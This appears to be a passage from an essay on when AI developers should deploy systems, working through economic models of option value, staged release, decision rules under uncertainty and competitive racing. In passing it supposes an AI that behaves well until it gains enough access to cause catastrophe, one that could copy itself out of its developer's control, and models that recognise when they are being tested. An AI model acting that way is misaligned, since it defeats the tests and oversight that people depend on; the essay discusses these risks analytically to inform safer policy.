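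If the harm is only 30, deploying now is worth 15 and waiting is still worth 9, so the company should deploy. The option value is still positive, at 3, because a later deployment without the test would be worth 6. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) stresses that a positive option value is a reason to wait, but other reasons can outweigh it. It quotes Arrow and Fisher's statement that an irreversible action can still be the right one.

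In general, if *p* is the probability that the system is unsafe, *H* is the harm and *b* is the benefit per period, waiting for a perfect test pays when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*b*

With a harm of 150, the break-even probability is 10/160, or 6.25%. Adding more periods to the example would not change this, because the company collects the later benefits of a safe system whether it deploys now or waits. A slower test would raise the break-even probability. If there were many periods and the test took two of them, waiting would give up 18 in benefits to avoid an expected harm of 15, so the company should deploy now.

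Real tests also miss some unsafe systems. If the test passes every safe system, waiting is better than deploying now only if the test catches at least 60% of the unsafe ones. The company's ability to withdraw the system matters just as much. If the company could notice trouble and withdraw the system early enough to keep the harm below 90, it should deploy now even though a perfect test is one period away.

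### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

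Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever happen. In one numerical example, that probability starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Sectors should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. A medical research system might begin by analysing old trial data and start work on live viruses much later.

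In the example, a disaster would do damage worth one to five times the output of each affected sector, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8% a year. Faster progress slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster progress speeds up adoption.

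These long delays result partly from the assumption that the new technology is no more productive than the old one at the start. With the slower growth rate, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that no sector should adopt it for the first 18 years. If the new technology were 50% more productive at the start, about 12% of sectors should adopt it at once and all of them within about 29 years. A company whose system already outperforms human researchers is closer to the second case.

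A private firm would adopt a new technology sooner than is best for society, because it bears only part of the damage. Firms might also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Separate taxes for each sector could correct this, but setting them requires detailed knowledge of the possible damage. A simpler policy is to ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, and let firms in other sectors choose freely.

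The case for delay depends most on the assumption that society learns at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also say that early adoption might speed up learning, but leave that possibility to later work.

### Learning by using

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) argues that if harms appear only in real use, the best way to learn about them is usually to adopt AI faster, especially if people can later stop using it. In the model, the chance of noticing a harmful technology in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

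Suppose adopting a technology is worth 10 per period, but a harmful technology also causes damage of 30 per period. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below one in three. If a regulator can learn from the first of two periods and reverse the decision, the limit rises to one in two. At a 40% probability of harm, for example, full adoption loses 2 on average in the first period. The regulator then withdraws the technology if it is harmful and keeps it otherwise, so the second period gains 6 on average.

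If adoption is irreversible, learning makes an optimistic regulator more cautious and a pessimistic one bolder. At a 30% probability of harm, a regulator that could learn nothing would adopt the technology everywhere. One that learns from use should start with about 58% of the economy and expand if no harm appears. At 35%, the first regulator would not adopt it at all, and the second should start with about 46%. (These figures come from the setup in Gans's 2024 draft, whose printed formulas for both cases contain algebraic slips.)

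When learning can take place in a laboratory, adoption no longer provides any information. Gans finds that the possibility of learning then delays adoption if adoption is irreversible and the regulator is optimistic, but otherwise does not change how much the regulator adopts at first. It therefore matters which harms laboratory tests can detect. Gans thinks that they work well when the process under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as with drugs and building materials, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by *Economic Policy*, the journal that published the paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

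Fisher and Hanemann made the same distinction about land in 1985. An oil company has to drill to find out whether the seabed holds oil, but biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting it down. They thought most environmental uncertainty was of the second kind. A frontier AI system probably involves both kinds. Before release, testers can measure whether it can explain how to make a pathogen, but they can't observe how millions of people will come to depend on it.

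### Failures that appear only at scale, or only once

Many AI developers defend gradual public deployment as a way to learn. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the risks were real and that the only appropriate way to address them was to "ship product and learn". Users find faults that testers miss, as they did within a day of ChatGPT's release. If developers release each improvement as it comes, they find the faults of weaker systems before they build stronger ones, and governments, schools and hospitals have time to adapt.

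This works for faults that are frequent, visible and limited in their effects, but it works badly for rare ones. If 10,000 people use a system without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the usual statistical rule for events not yet observed. Among 100 million users, that rate would mean 30,000 incidents. Other failures happen only at scale, so a trial in one hospital, for example, would not reveal them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) note in *AI Safety and Competition* that if many banks or hospitals rely on the same few AI systems, one fault could disrupt them all at once.

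The most serious objection concerns failures that happen only once. A system that behaved well until it had enough access to cause a catastrophe would produce a long record of safe use. Each safe year would make its developer more confident, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but that confidence would be mistaken. If the catastrophe were large enough, nobody would be left to learn from it. Gans's model doesn't cover this case because its regulator always has a second period in which to respond. Gans also mainly considers familiar harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks.

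Slow harms cause a milder version of the same problem. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for this in their model by treating first-period harm as only a noisy guide to long-run harm. A year of use might reveal that a medical system makes dosing errors, but not that young doctors who rely on it never learn to diagnose patients themselves.

### When nobody trusts the probabilities

All of these results depend on a probability of harm, which nobody has measured for a frontier AI system. In the two-period example, the right choice changes at 6.25%, and informed people's estimates differ by far more than the gap between 6.25% and 10%. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, some of which don't use probabilities.

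The table applies them to the original example, with a harm of 150 and a perfect test after one period. Regret is the difference between what the company gets and the most it could have got if it had known whether the system was safe.

| Choice | If safe | If unsafe | Expected value at 10% risk | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 | −150 | 3 | −150 | 150 |
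| Wait for the test | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A company that maximises expected value waits. Under maximin, the company picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Waiting and never deploying both have a worst outcome of 0, but waiting is better because it gains 10 if the system is safe. Under minimax regret, the company picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is again waiting.

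Under the version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This permits the company to wait but doesn't settle how long it should wait or how much it should give up to do so. Under stricter versions, a developer may not deploy a system that might do serious or irreversible harm until it has shown that the system is safe, so the company would have to wait for the test.

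So all the rules agree on waiting in the original example. They disagree once the numbers change.

| Rule | Harm 30, perfect test | Harm 5, perfect test | Harm 150, test that can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 10% risk | Deploy now | Deploy now | Wait, if the test catches over 60% |
| Minimax regret | Wait | Deploy now | Never deploy |
| Maximin | Wait | Wait | Never deploy |
| Strict precaution | Wait | Depends on whether 5 is serious | Never deploy |

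The last column is the most realistic, because every real test can miss an unsafe system. Waiting for an imperfect test also has a worst outcome of −150, and under three of the rules, the company should never deploy. That would be true even if the test caught 99.9% of unsafe systems. A developer that strictly followed maximin would have no reason to improve its tests, since only a perfect test could change its decision.

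Expected value has the opposite weakness, because it requires a probability and a company that wants to deploy can choose a low one. A compromise is to check each option across a range of probabilities. If the true risk is somewhere between 1% and 20%, waiting for a perfect test leaves the company at most 8.4 worse off than deploying now, and may leave it as much as 22 better off. A cautious company could decide to wait on that basis without settling on a single probability. RAND, a research institute, has used a more elaborate method of this kind to study automated vehicles. The OECD adds that delay can help because people may learn more about the probabilities while they wait.

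### Whether precaution also rules out waiting

The standard objection to the precautionary principle is that waiting can also have serious and irreversible effects, so a strict version of the principle forbids every option. The OECD describes this problem in climate policy, where cutting emissions commits money that nobody can recover, but postponing the cuts allows irreversible warming. For the medical research company, the irreversible effect of waiting is that people die during the delay.

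In the two-period example, even a very unlikely harm can reverse the recommendation of a worst-case rule. Suppose an epidemic might break out while the company waits and cause harm of 200, and that the system would stop it if already deployed, even if the system is unsafe in other ways. The worst outcome of waiting is now −200, compared with −150 for deploying, so maximin recommends deploying at once, as does minimax regret. Neither rule depends on the epidemic's probability, so even a one-in-a-million chance is enough. A company that maximised expected value would still wait unless the probability of an epidemic was above 3%.

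Defenders of precaution have several replies. One is to consider only dangers supported by some evidence, and to require the same standard of evidence for the dangers of acting and of waiting. This would prevent an invented epidemic from determining the decision. But it also reintroduces probabilities, since someone has to judge how much evidence is enough.

Another reply is that the company can end a delay whenever it chooses but may be unable to end the effects of a deployment. If the epidemic began, the company could reconsider and deploy the next day. This is the option value argument again. It is good when the harm from waiting builds up gradually and visibly, but weaker if the harm arrives too fast for a late deployment to help, or if a rival might act first.

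A third reply applies precaution only to harms that people could not recover from, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Deaths during a delay are terrible, but society can still learn and choose again, so precaution clearly favors waiting for the most dangerous systems. The reply gives little guidance on a medical system whose worst plausible failure would kill thousands of people, because a year's delay might also kill thousands.

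The objection therefore shows that precaution alone can't settle every decision, but one kind of error could still be worse than the other.

### Limited release

Even if some faults appear only in real use, a developer can choose how much use to allow at first. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small experiments over a pause in development, so that people can discover harms while they can still limit the damage.

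Suppose the company in the two-period example first releases the system to 10% of its users. If the benefit and the harm both shrink in proportion, and the limited release is certain to reveal whether the system is unsafe, it is worth (0.9 × 11) − (0.1 × 15) = 8.4. That is slightly less than waiting for a perfect laboratory test (9) and much more than deploying to everyone (3). A company without a good laboratory test should therefore prefer the limited release.

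The trial is better than a full release only if it would expose an unsafe system at least 60% of the time. Fisher and Hanemann raised the same issue when they asked how much of a site a developer must build on before learning anything useful. A small trial is very useful if the first few users reveal most of what there is to know, but it mostly delays the benefits if faults appear only among millions of users.

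The other condition is that a smaller release does less harm. This is reasonable to assume for dosing errors, which become more common as more patients use the system, but not for a system that could help one user start a pandemic or could copy itself out of the company's control. If a release to 10% of users could still do the full harm of 150, its value would be −5.1, lower than that of deploying to everyone, because the company would take the whole risk for a tenth of the first period's benefit. A developer needs to rule out such dangers by other means before a limited release makes sense.

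Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy for limited release. In the first stage, a regulator allows full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone. Otherwise, it permits a trial with a maximum number of users. In the second stage, the regulator reviews the results and either approves the system for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. The optimal trial is larger when the information would be more valuable and smaller when each extra user would do more harm.

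In their model, a trial of some size is always worthwhile if the developer can reverse it, however dangerous the system looks. This follows from assuming that the developer learns a lot from the first few users, that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, and that a trial has no fixed costs. They acknowledge that with fixed costs, some systems would not be worth testing.

They also explain why a regulator might set these limits directly instead of making developers pay for harm. Developers in the model tend to be more optimistic than the public. One that believes its system is harmless expects to pay no damages, so the threat of them doesn't slow it down. A tax based on expected harm could correct for this optimism, but only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. A limit on the number of users works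 whatever the developer believes, and even when the harm would be more than the company could pay for.

For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend the simpler rule of allowing those whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbidding the rest. They derive this rule by giving the second period no weight, which removes the reason to test. But a trial that the developer can't undo may still show whether to expand. In Gans's model, for example, a regulator facing an irreversible choice often does best to start with part of the economy.

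A developer can also learn from other companies' releases. In Choi and colleagues' two-firm model, a firm may delay its own release to learn from its rival's, but competition can also push both firms to deploy too early.

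## Whether deploying first forestalls a worse deployment

A careful developer that deploys too early may cause a catastrophe, but one that waits too long may let a less careful rival launch first. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later joined the AI company Anthropic, described this dilemma in *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022). He recommends several measures that have little to do with speed, such as testing for danger and monitoring other developers. He also wants careful developers to stay ahead, so that they can deploy safe systems widely before anyone else deploys a dangerous one. The safe systems could, for instance, find and repair the security flaws that a dangerous system would exploit.

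Others apply the argument to countries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI has described US-led AI as the only hedge against an authoritarian alternative.

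The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that such a race is self-defeating. In his view, nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, and a race leaves too little time to learn how. The winner would lose control of its own system, so it would hardly matter which country had built it. Tegmark would rather each country, out of self-interest, set safety standards for its own companies and build AI tools that people can control.

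Karnofsky and Amodei think that a careful leader's system would be much safer than its rival's, and that the lead would change what the rival could do. Tegmark thinks that in a race both systems would be too dangerous to launch. So they disagree mostly about how risky each system would be.

### Adding a rival to the waiting rule

A developer without a rival should launch when the yearly fall in its risk, *kP*, no longer exceeds the yearly loss from deaths, *m*(1 − *P*). A rival adds another cost of waiting. Let *h* be the rate per year at which the rival might launch, and *R* the probability that the rival's system causes a catastrophe. If the rival launches first, the world faces a risk of *R* instead of *P*. The developer should then launch when

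*kP* = *m*(1 − *P*) + *h*(*R* − *P*), or equivalently *P* = (*m* + *hR*) / (*k* + *m* + *h*)

With *m* at 2.5%, *k* at 10%, *h* at 30% and *R* at 50%, the acceptable risk rises from 20% to 41%. A developer that starts at a 50% risk should wait about two years instead of nine, and the rival has a 44% chance of launching in that time.

When there is a rival, deaths during the delay have much less effect on how much risk is acceptable. Using the more realistic death rate of 0.75% for short delays lowers the acceptable risk only from 41% to 39%, compared with a drop from 20% to 7% without a rival.

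In the example of the medical research company, the rival is about six months from launching, a launch rate of 200% a year. The company's risk is 6.6% and falls at 105% a year. On the same extreme assumptions as before (a safe system ends nearly all deaths and an unsafe one kills everyone), the company should launch at once if the rival's risk is 10%, wait about a month if it is 8%, and wait about ten months if it is 3%. Nobody can estimate a competitor's risk that precisely, especially a company that wants to launch first.

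If *R* is lower than *P*, the new term is negative, and the rival is a reason to wait. The term also shrinks if the rival keeps improving its system. If the two risks are equal and fall together, the term is always zero and the acceptable risk returns to 20%.

### Whether the first launch stops the second

The rule assumes that launching first ends the race. Suppose instead that it stops the rival only with probability *q*, and that otherwise the rival launches soon afterwards anyway. Suppose also that the company would not launch at all if the rival launched first, since the rival's system, if safe, would supply the same benefits. The rule still works, but with *R* replaced by

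*R*′ = *qR* / (1 − (1 − *q*)*R*)

The other numbers in the table are the same as before.

| Chance that launching first stops the rival | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 41% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 0% | 6% |

At 25%, the company should behave as if it had no rival. Below that, the rival is a reason to wait, because a launch that cannot stop the rival exposes the world to two dangerous systems, when waiting might have exposed it to only one. If the company would launch even after the rival had, the world faces the rival's risk either way, and the acceptable risk is 20%.

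A superintelligence might give its owner enough power to stop every competitor, but a medical research system wouldn't. The medical system could still take customers and investors from the rival, or strengthen defences against a dangerous system, as Karnofsky hopes. But it could also show the rival what is possible and encourage investors to fund an imitation, which would raise *h*. Anyone who wants to launch early to protect the public needs to explain how the launch would change the rival's behaviour.

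### Cutting safety to win

The rule takes the rival's risk and launch rate as given, but in a real race each developer's choices affect the other's. Economists and political scientists study such interactions with game theory, usually by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this kind. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At the maximum enmity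 of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes its system more dangerous in the one case in *n* when it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

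*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and *µ* = 1, the winner's safety is 50%, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time.

The table shows how the chance of disaster changes if each team knows its own capability (private information) or everyone's (public information).

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
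|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Teams take the most risk when they know they need to. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team knows it can win only by giving up safety. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. When that lead is small, the leader has to cut its safety almost to zero, or the second team could overtake it by cutting its own. Teams that don't know even their own capability all choose the same moderate level of safety.

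Armstrong and colleagues call the effect of information surprising, and basing a policy of secrecy on it would be risky. Developers usually know something about their own abilities, so the practical choice is between private and public information, and the table shows that either can be safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that public information is usually safer. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart, and cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. The second effect is larger only when a small lead can decide the race.

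Lower enmity reduces the danger under every assumption about information. So does a higher *µ*, which means that skill matters more than taking risks. However, the model leaves out time. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't wait, watch the others or respond to them. The model also assumes that the first AI ends the race, which is what anyone arguing for pre-emption most needs to establish.

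### Safer technology and desperate laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a race between two states over many rounds. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology, such as an AI weapon, and has some chance of moving up a level in each round. It can wait, or deploy any version up to its current level. The most powerful version it can build is the most likely to win but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A weaker version that it understands better is safer. A state at the top level, however, has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

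In this model, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example with fairly low enmity, a state's weaker version causes a disaster in 5% of attempts. If its most powerful version causes one in more than about 20% of attempts, both states can hold back from using it, and if the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version. If researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version to 16%, each state uses it at every stage of the race, so a state that would have accepted a 5% risk per attempt now accepts 16%.

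Making AI safer can lead states to use more powerful versions. This is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each one has become less dangerous. Once states are already using their most powerful versions, further safety improvements make a disaster less likely. The effect is strongest when rivals are still cautious. Safety research is more likely to reduce the danger between bitter enemies, because they may already be reckless. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety improvement until they can offer a large one, or make weaker versions safer so that states choose those instead.

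A developer that shares its safety methods with a rival should account for how they change the rival's risk. If adopting them cuts that risk from 50% to 20%, the developer has much less reason to launch first. But some of the improvement is lost if the rival also launches sooner or builds a more powerful system.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state far behind gives up, and one level with its rival can be careful. The danger comes from a state that is behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning if it neglects safety, and that regards losing as nearly as bad as a disaster. The leader may then deploy a riskier system than it would like, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Pre-emption is rational for the leader in this case, but the laggard is reckless mainly because it expects to lose, so lower enmity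 would reduce the danger from both.

These results are best cases, because when the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk. Real states may do worse. They also assume that winning ends the race and that the loser then poses no danger. When they change the model so that a disaster harms only the state that causes it, the leader no longer has a safety reason to pre-empt its rival, but competition still leads both to take risks.

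### Deploying too early for market share, or waiting for a rival's mistakes

Companies also launch early to win customers. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two identical firms each decide whether to launch now or test for a period first. A firm that launches an unsafe system pays for part of the damage and then withdraws it. A firm that launches first with a safe system keeps more than half the market after the other firm enters, perhaps because it has learned from its users' data or customers find it hard to switch.

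Suppose a firm with the whole market earns 100 per period from a safe system and pays 1,000 in damages for an unsafe one. Each system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and the two risks have a correlation of 0.5. Testing takes one period and is perfectly accurate. If a firm that launches first keeps 70% of the market, their formulas give the following expected profits over two periods.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches now |
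|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 47 each | Company 30, rival 54 |
| Company launches now | Company 54, rival 30 | 42 each |

Each firm does better by launching now, whatever the other does. Both therefore launch and earn 42 each, although they would have earned 47 each if both had waited. This race to the bottom happens even though the firms know that a perfect test is one period away.

Whether the firms launch or wait depends on how much of the market the first to launch keeps. With these numbers, both launch if it keeps more than about 62%, and both wait if it keeps less than about 56%. In between, each firm launches only if it expects the other to, so a rumour of a rival's launch could start a race that neither wants. A race is also more likely when the firms' systems are similar. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms expect to compete for customers later and have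 more to gain from being first.

With poor tests, the opposite can happen. Suppose both systems have exactly the same flaws, so either firm can learn everything from the other's launch. Suppose also that tests catch 75% of unsafe systems, the first firm to launch keeps 60% of the market, and the risk is 14%. The firms would then earn more in total if at least one launched immediately, but neither does because each would rather let the other take the risk. The delay loses the firms money, but if the damage to society is much greater than what the firms pay, and the two periods matter about equally, society is usually better off when both wait.

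Choi and colleagues suggest raising developers' liability in line with the harm to society and making it less valuable to be first. Public support for open-weight models could help reduce the value of being first. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms can withdraw an unsafe system but don't choose how much to spend on safety, and harm is proportional to market share. A careful first mover would therefore reduce the damage from a dangerous rival by taking its customers. Like limiting a release, taking a rival's customers works for dosing errors but not for a system that could help a single user start a pandemic.

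### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

One might expect developers to slow down if they believe that a mistake would kill everyone, themselves included. Tan argues that in a winner-takes-all race it makes no difference how bad the catastrophe would be. The first player to deploy gains the value of the AI, *V*, if it is safe, which has probability *π*. It also pays the cost of deployment, *I*. If the AI is unsafe, both players lose *D*. The expected payoffs are therefore

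Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever *πV* exceeds *I*. Suppose that *π* is 90%, *I* is $9 billion and *D* is $900 billion. A player would rather lead than follow if the AI is worth more than $10 billion, but the leader's expected payoff is positive only if the AI is worth more than $110 billion. Between those values, players race to deploy even though they expect a net loss, and Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If *D* doubles, the upper limit rises to $210 billion and the lower one stays at $10 billion, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

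This assumes that if one player holds back, the other will certainly deploy an equally dangerous system. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that nobody deploys. Holding back then avoids a tenth of the expected catastrophe, and the lower limit rises from $10 billion to $20 billion. If the catastrophe is also ten times as bad, the limit rises to $110 billion. So the size of the catastrophe matters whenever one player's restraint might prevent it. Tan acknowledges that in another model of the same race, players can cooperate before it begins, and he applies his own model to the stage when a rival's deployment is already the default.

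Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a nearly opposite conclusion by modeling two firms that respond to each other. The firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can "race" at full speed or "pace" itself by going only as fast as safety research allows.

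The outcome depends on how the chance of disaster compares with the profits the firms give up by slowing down. Suppose that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by 40% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 20%, and safety advances at half that speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up 10 percentage points of annual profit growth, while a firm that slows down alone gives up 20. For simplicity, suppose that the chance of disaster is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety.

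| Yearly chance of disaster when ahead of safety | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | Racing only |
| 10% to 20% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 20% | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

Below 10%, racing is worth the risk even for the two firms combined. Above 20%, a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, because the disaster would end its own profits too. Between the two, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this range, firms that start level would be worth 16% more if both paced than if both raced. But a leader that paces itself until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, is worth 1.5% less than if it had never slowed down.

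Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that stay within safety limits then give up less growth. This effect is the opposite of risk compensation, and both may occur. A safety advance may persuade a cautious state to deploy a powerful weapon, but if advances keep coming, two firms may lose little by waiting for them.

Firms can agree to pace themselves only if they would notice cheating in time. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model so that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys what it has built. In the example above, if firms also discount future profits at 30% a year and the yearly chance of disaster is 11%, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than about six months. At 18%, the delay can be as long as seven years, and above 20%, pacing can last however long the delay is. In the middle range, firms could therefore gain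 by letting outside evaluators see and report on their internal models.

This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raises the risk. In their model, teams can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, teams can also use it to check whether a rival is holding back and respond if it isn't.

Monitoring could become less helpful near the end of a race. Tan expects it to calm players while both are far from deployment, because a leader that can see its rival is years behind has no need to hurry. But a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may launch an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan argues for this without deriving it from the model, though the laggard resembles the desperate state in the GovAI model. He recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the winner's gains. With the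 numbers above, the follower would need about 48% of the value for both players to wait as long as is best for them jointly.

Fudenberg and Koh's result is encouraging only if firms believe the danger is high. A developer that thinks disaster is unlikely, even wrongly, will race, and its rivals will then find it harder to hold back. The model also has only two firms, and both know how far safety research has advanced.

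### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers with no wish to beat each other may deploy too early. Suppose that five developers can each build the same kind of system, and that it is unsafe. Each tests it independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each deploys whenever its own tests say that the system is safe, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The probability is 65% with ten developers and 88% with 20. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member is likely to be the most mistaken. This can happen even if every member wants only what is best for the world.

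A second independent test makes one company less likely to deploy an unsafe system, but independent judgement by five companies makes deployment more likely if approval by any one of them is enough. With a 10% chance of approval at each company, the chance of deployment would stay at 10% only if all five made exactly the same mistakes.

The developers could greatly reduce the danger by deciding together. If they deployed a system only when at least three of the five judged it safe, the chance of deploying an unsafe one would fall from 41% to 0.9%. Requiring all five to agree would reduce that chance to 0.001%, but if each developer wrongly rejects 5% of safe systems, it would also block 23% of them, compared with about 0.1% under a majority vote.

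A developer can also apply this reasoning on its own. Suppose that one system in ten is unsafe and the error rates are as above. If a system passes the developer's tests, the risk that it is unsafe falls from 10% to about 1.2%. But if the developer then learns that four equally good and independent testers found the same system unsafe, the risk rises above 99%, and the developer should treat its own result as a mistake.

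Real developers rarely get such clear information. They test different systems, share some methods and blind spots, and may hold a system back for commercial reasons. A rival's decision not to deploy is therefore much weaker evidence than a failed test. But if several competent developers could deploy something and none has, a developer about to go first should at least find out why.

### A developer that believes it is the careful one

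Concern about safety can make a developer hurry. Tan adds to his model a player that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Deploying first then has an extra benefit, which he calls the saviour premium:

*D* × (*π* of its own system − *π* of the rival's)

Suppose that the player in the earlier example thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%. The premium is then $90 billion, ten times the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing to it. The premium grows with how bad the player thinks a catastrophe would be, so the developers most worried about AI have the strongest reason to race.

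The saviour premium comes from a developer's belief about its rival, which distinguishes it from the unilateralist's curse, although Tan describes it as a form of the curse. The curse comes from errors about whether a system is safe and can occur without any rivalry. A developer can suffer from both if it overestimates the safety of its own system and underestimates the safety of its competitor's.

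Tan finds that the leaders of several companies believe they are more careful than their rivals. Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Altman has defended OpenAI's releases as a way to help society adapt. They can't all be running the most careful company. A developer's belief that it is more careful is therefore weak evidence that it is, since developers would probably believe this either way.

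The mistake can lead rivals to launch years too early. For example, say two developers both have a true risk of 35%, which falls by 10% a year, but each believes that its own risk is 20% and the other's is 50%. With the same launch rate and death rate as before, each uses the rule with a rival to calculate an acceptable risk of 41%, and launches immediately. If both had known the true risks and trusted each other to keep improving at the same pace, they would have waited more than five years, until the risk was 20%. Both calculated correctly from their mistaken estimates, and each may believe that it is protecting the world from the other.

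A developer can guard against this by having the same outsiders test both systems with the same methods, if the rival agrees. If that is impossible, it can at least ask whether it would still launch if its own risk equaled the rival's. In the medical research example, the choice between launching at once and waiting a month depended on a difference of two percentage points in the rival's risk, which no one can measure with current tests.

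A laboratory that waits while its rivals continue may not achieve much. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories that start with AI able to automate programming research and race to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. When they race, they take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that best serves the three together, they would take 69 months and face a chance of about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls by much less. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a published scenario, so the comparison between the policies is more informative than the percentages.

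Besides launching now or waiting alone, a careful developer can offer to wait if its rivals do, and let outsiders inspect its internal models so that the rivals can check that it is waiting. Such conditional restraint can last in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, and a rival that accepts it no longer gives the developer a reason to launch early. If the rival refuses, the developer has learned something about *h* and *R*, but it still has to show that its own launch would stop the rival's.

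## How much a passed safety test shows

A developer deciding whether to launch before a rival, or to wait if the rival also waits, needs to know how dangerous its own system is. It estimates this mostly from safety tests. Since 2025, several groups have checked how reliable these tests are. Some compared test results with what models did after release, some hid a known flaw in a model and asked auditors to find it, and some measured how often models recognise that they are being tested.

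### Forecasts checked against real use

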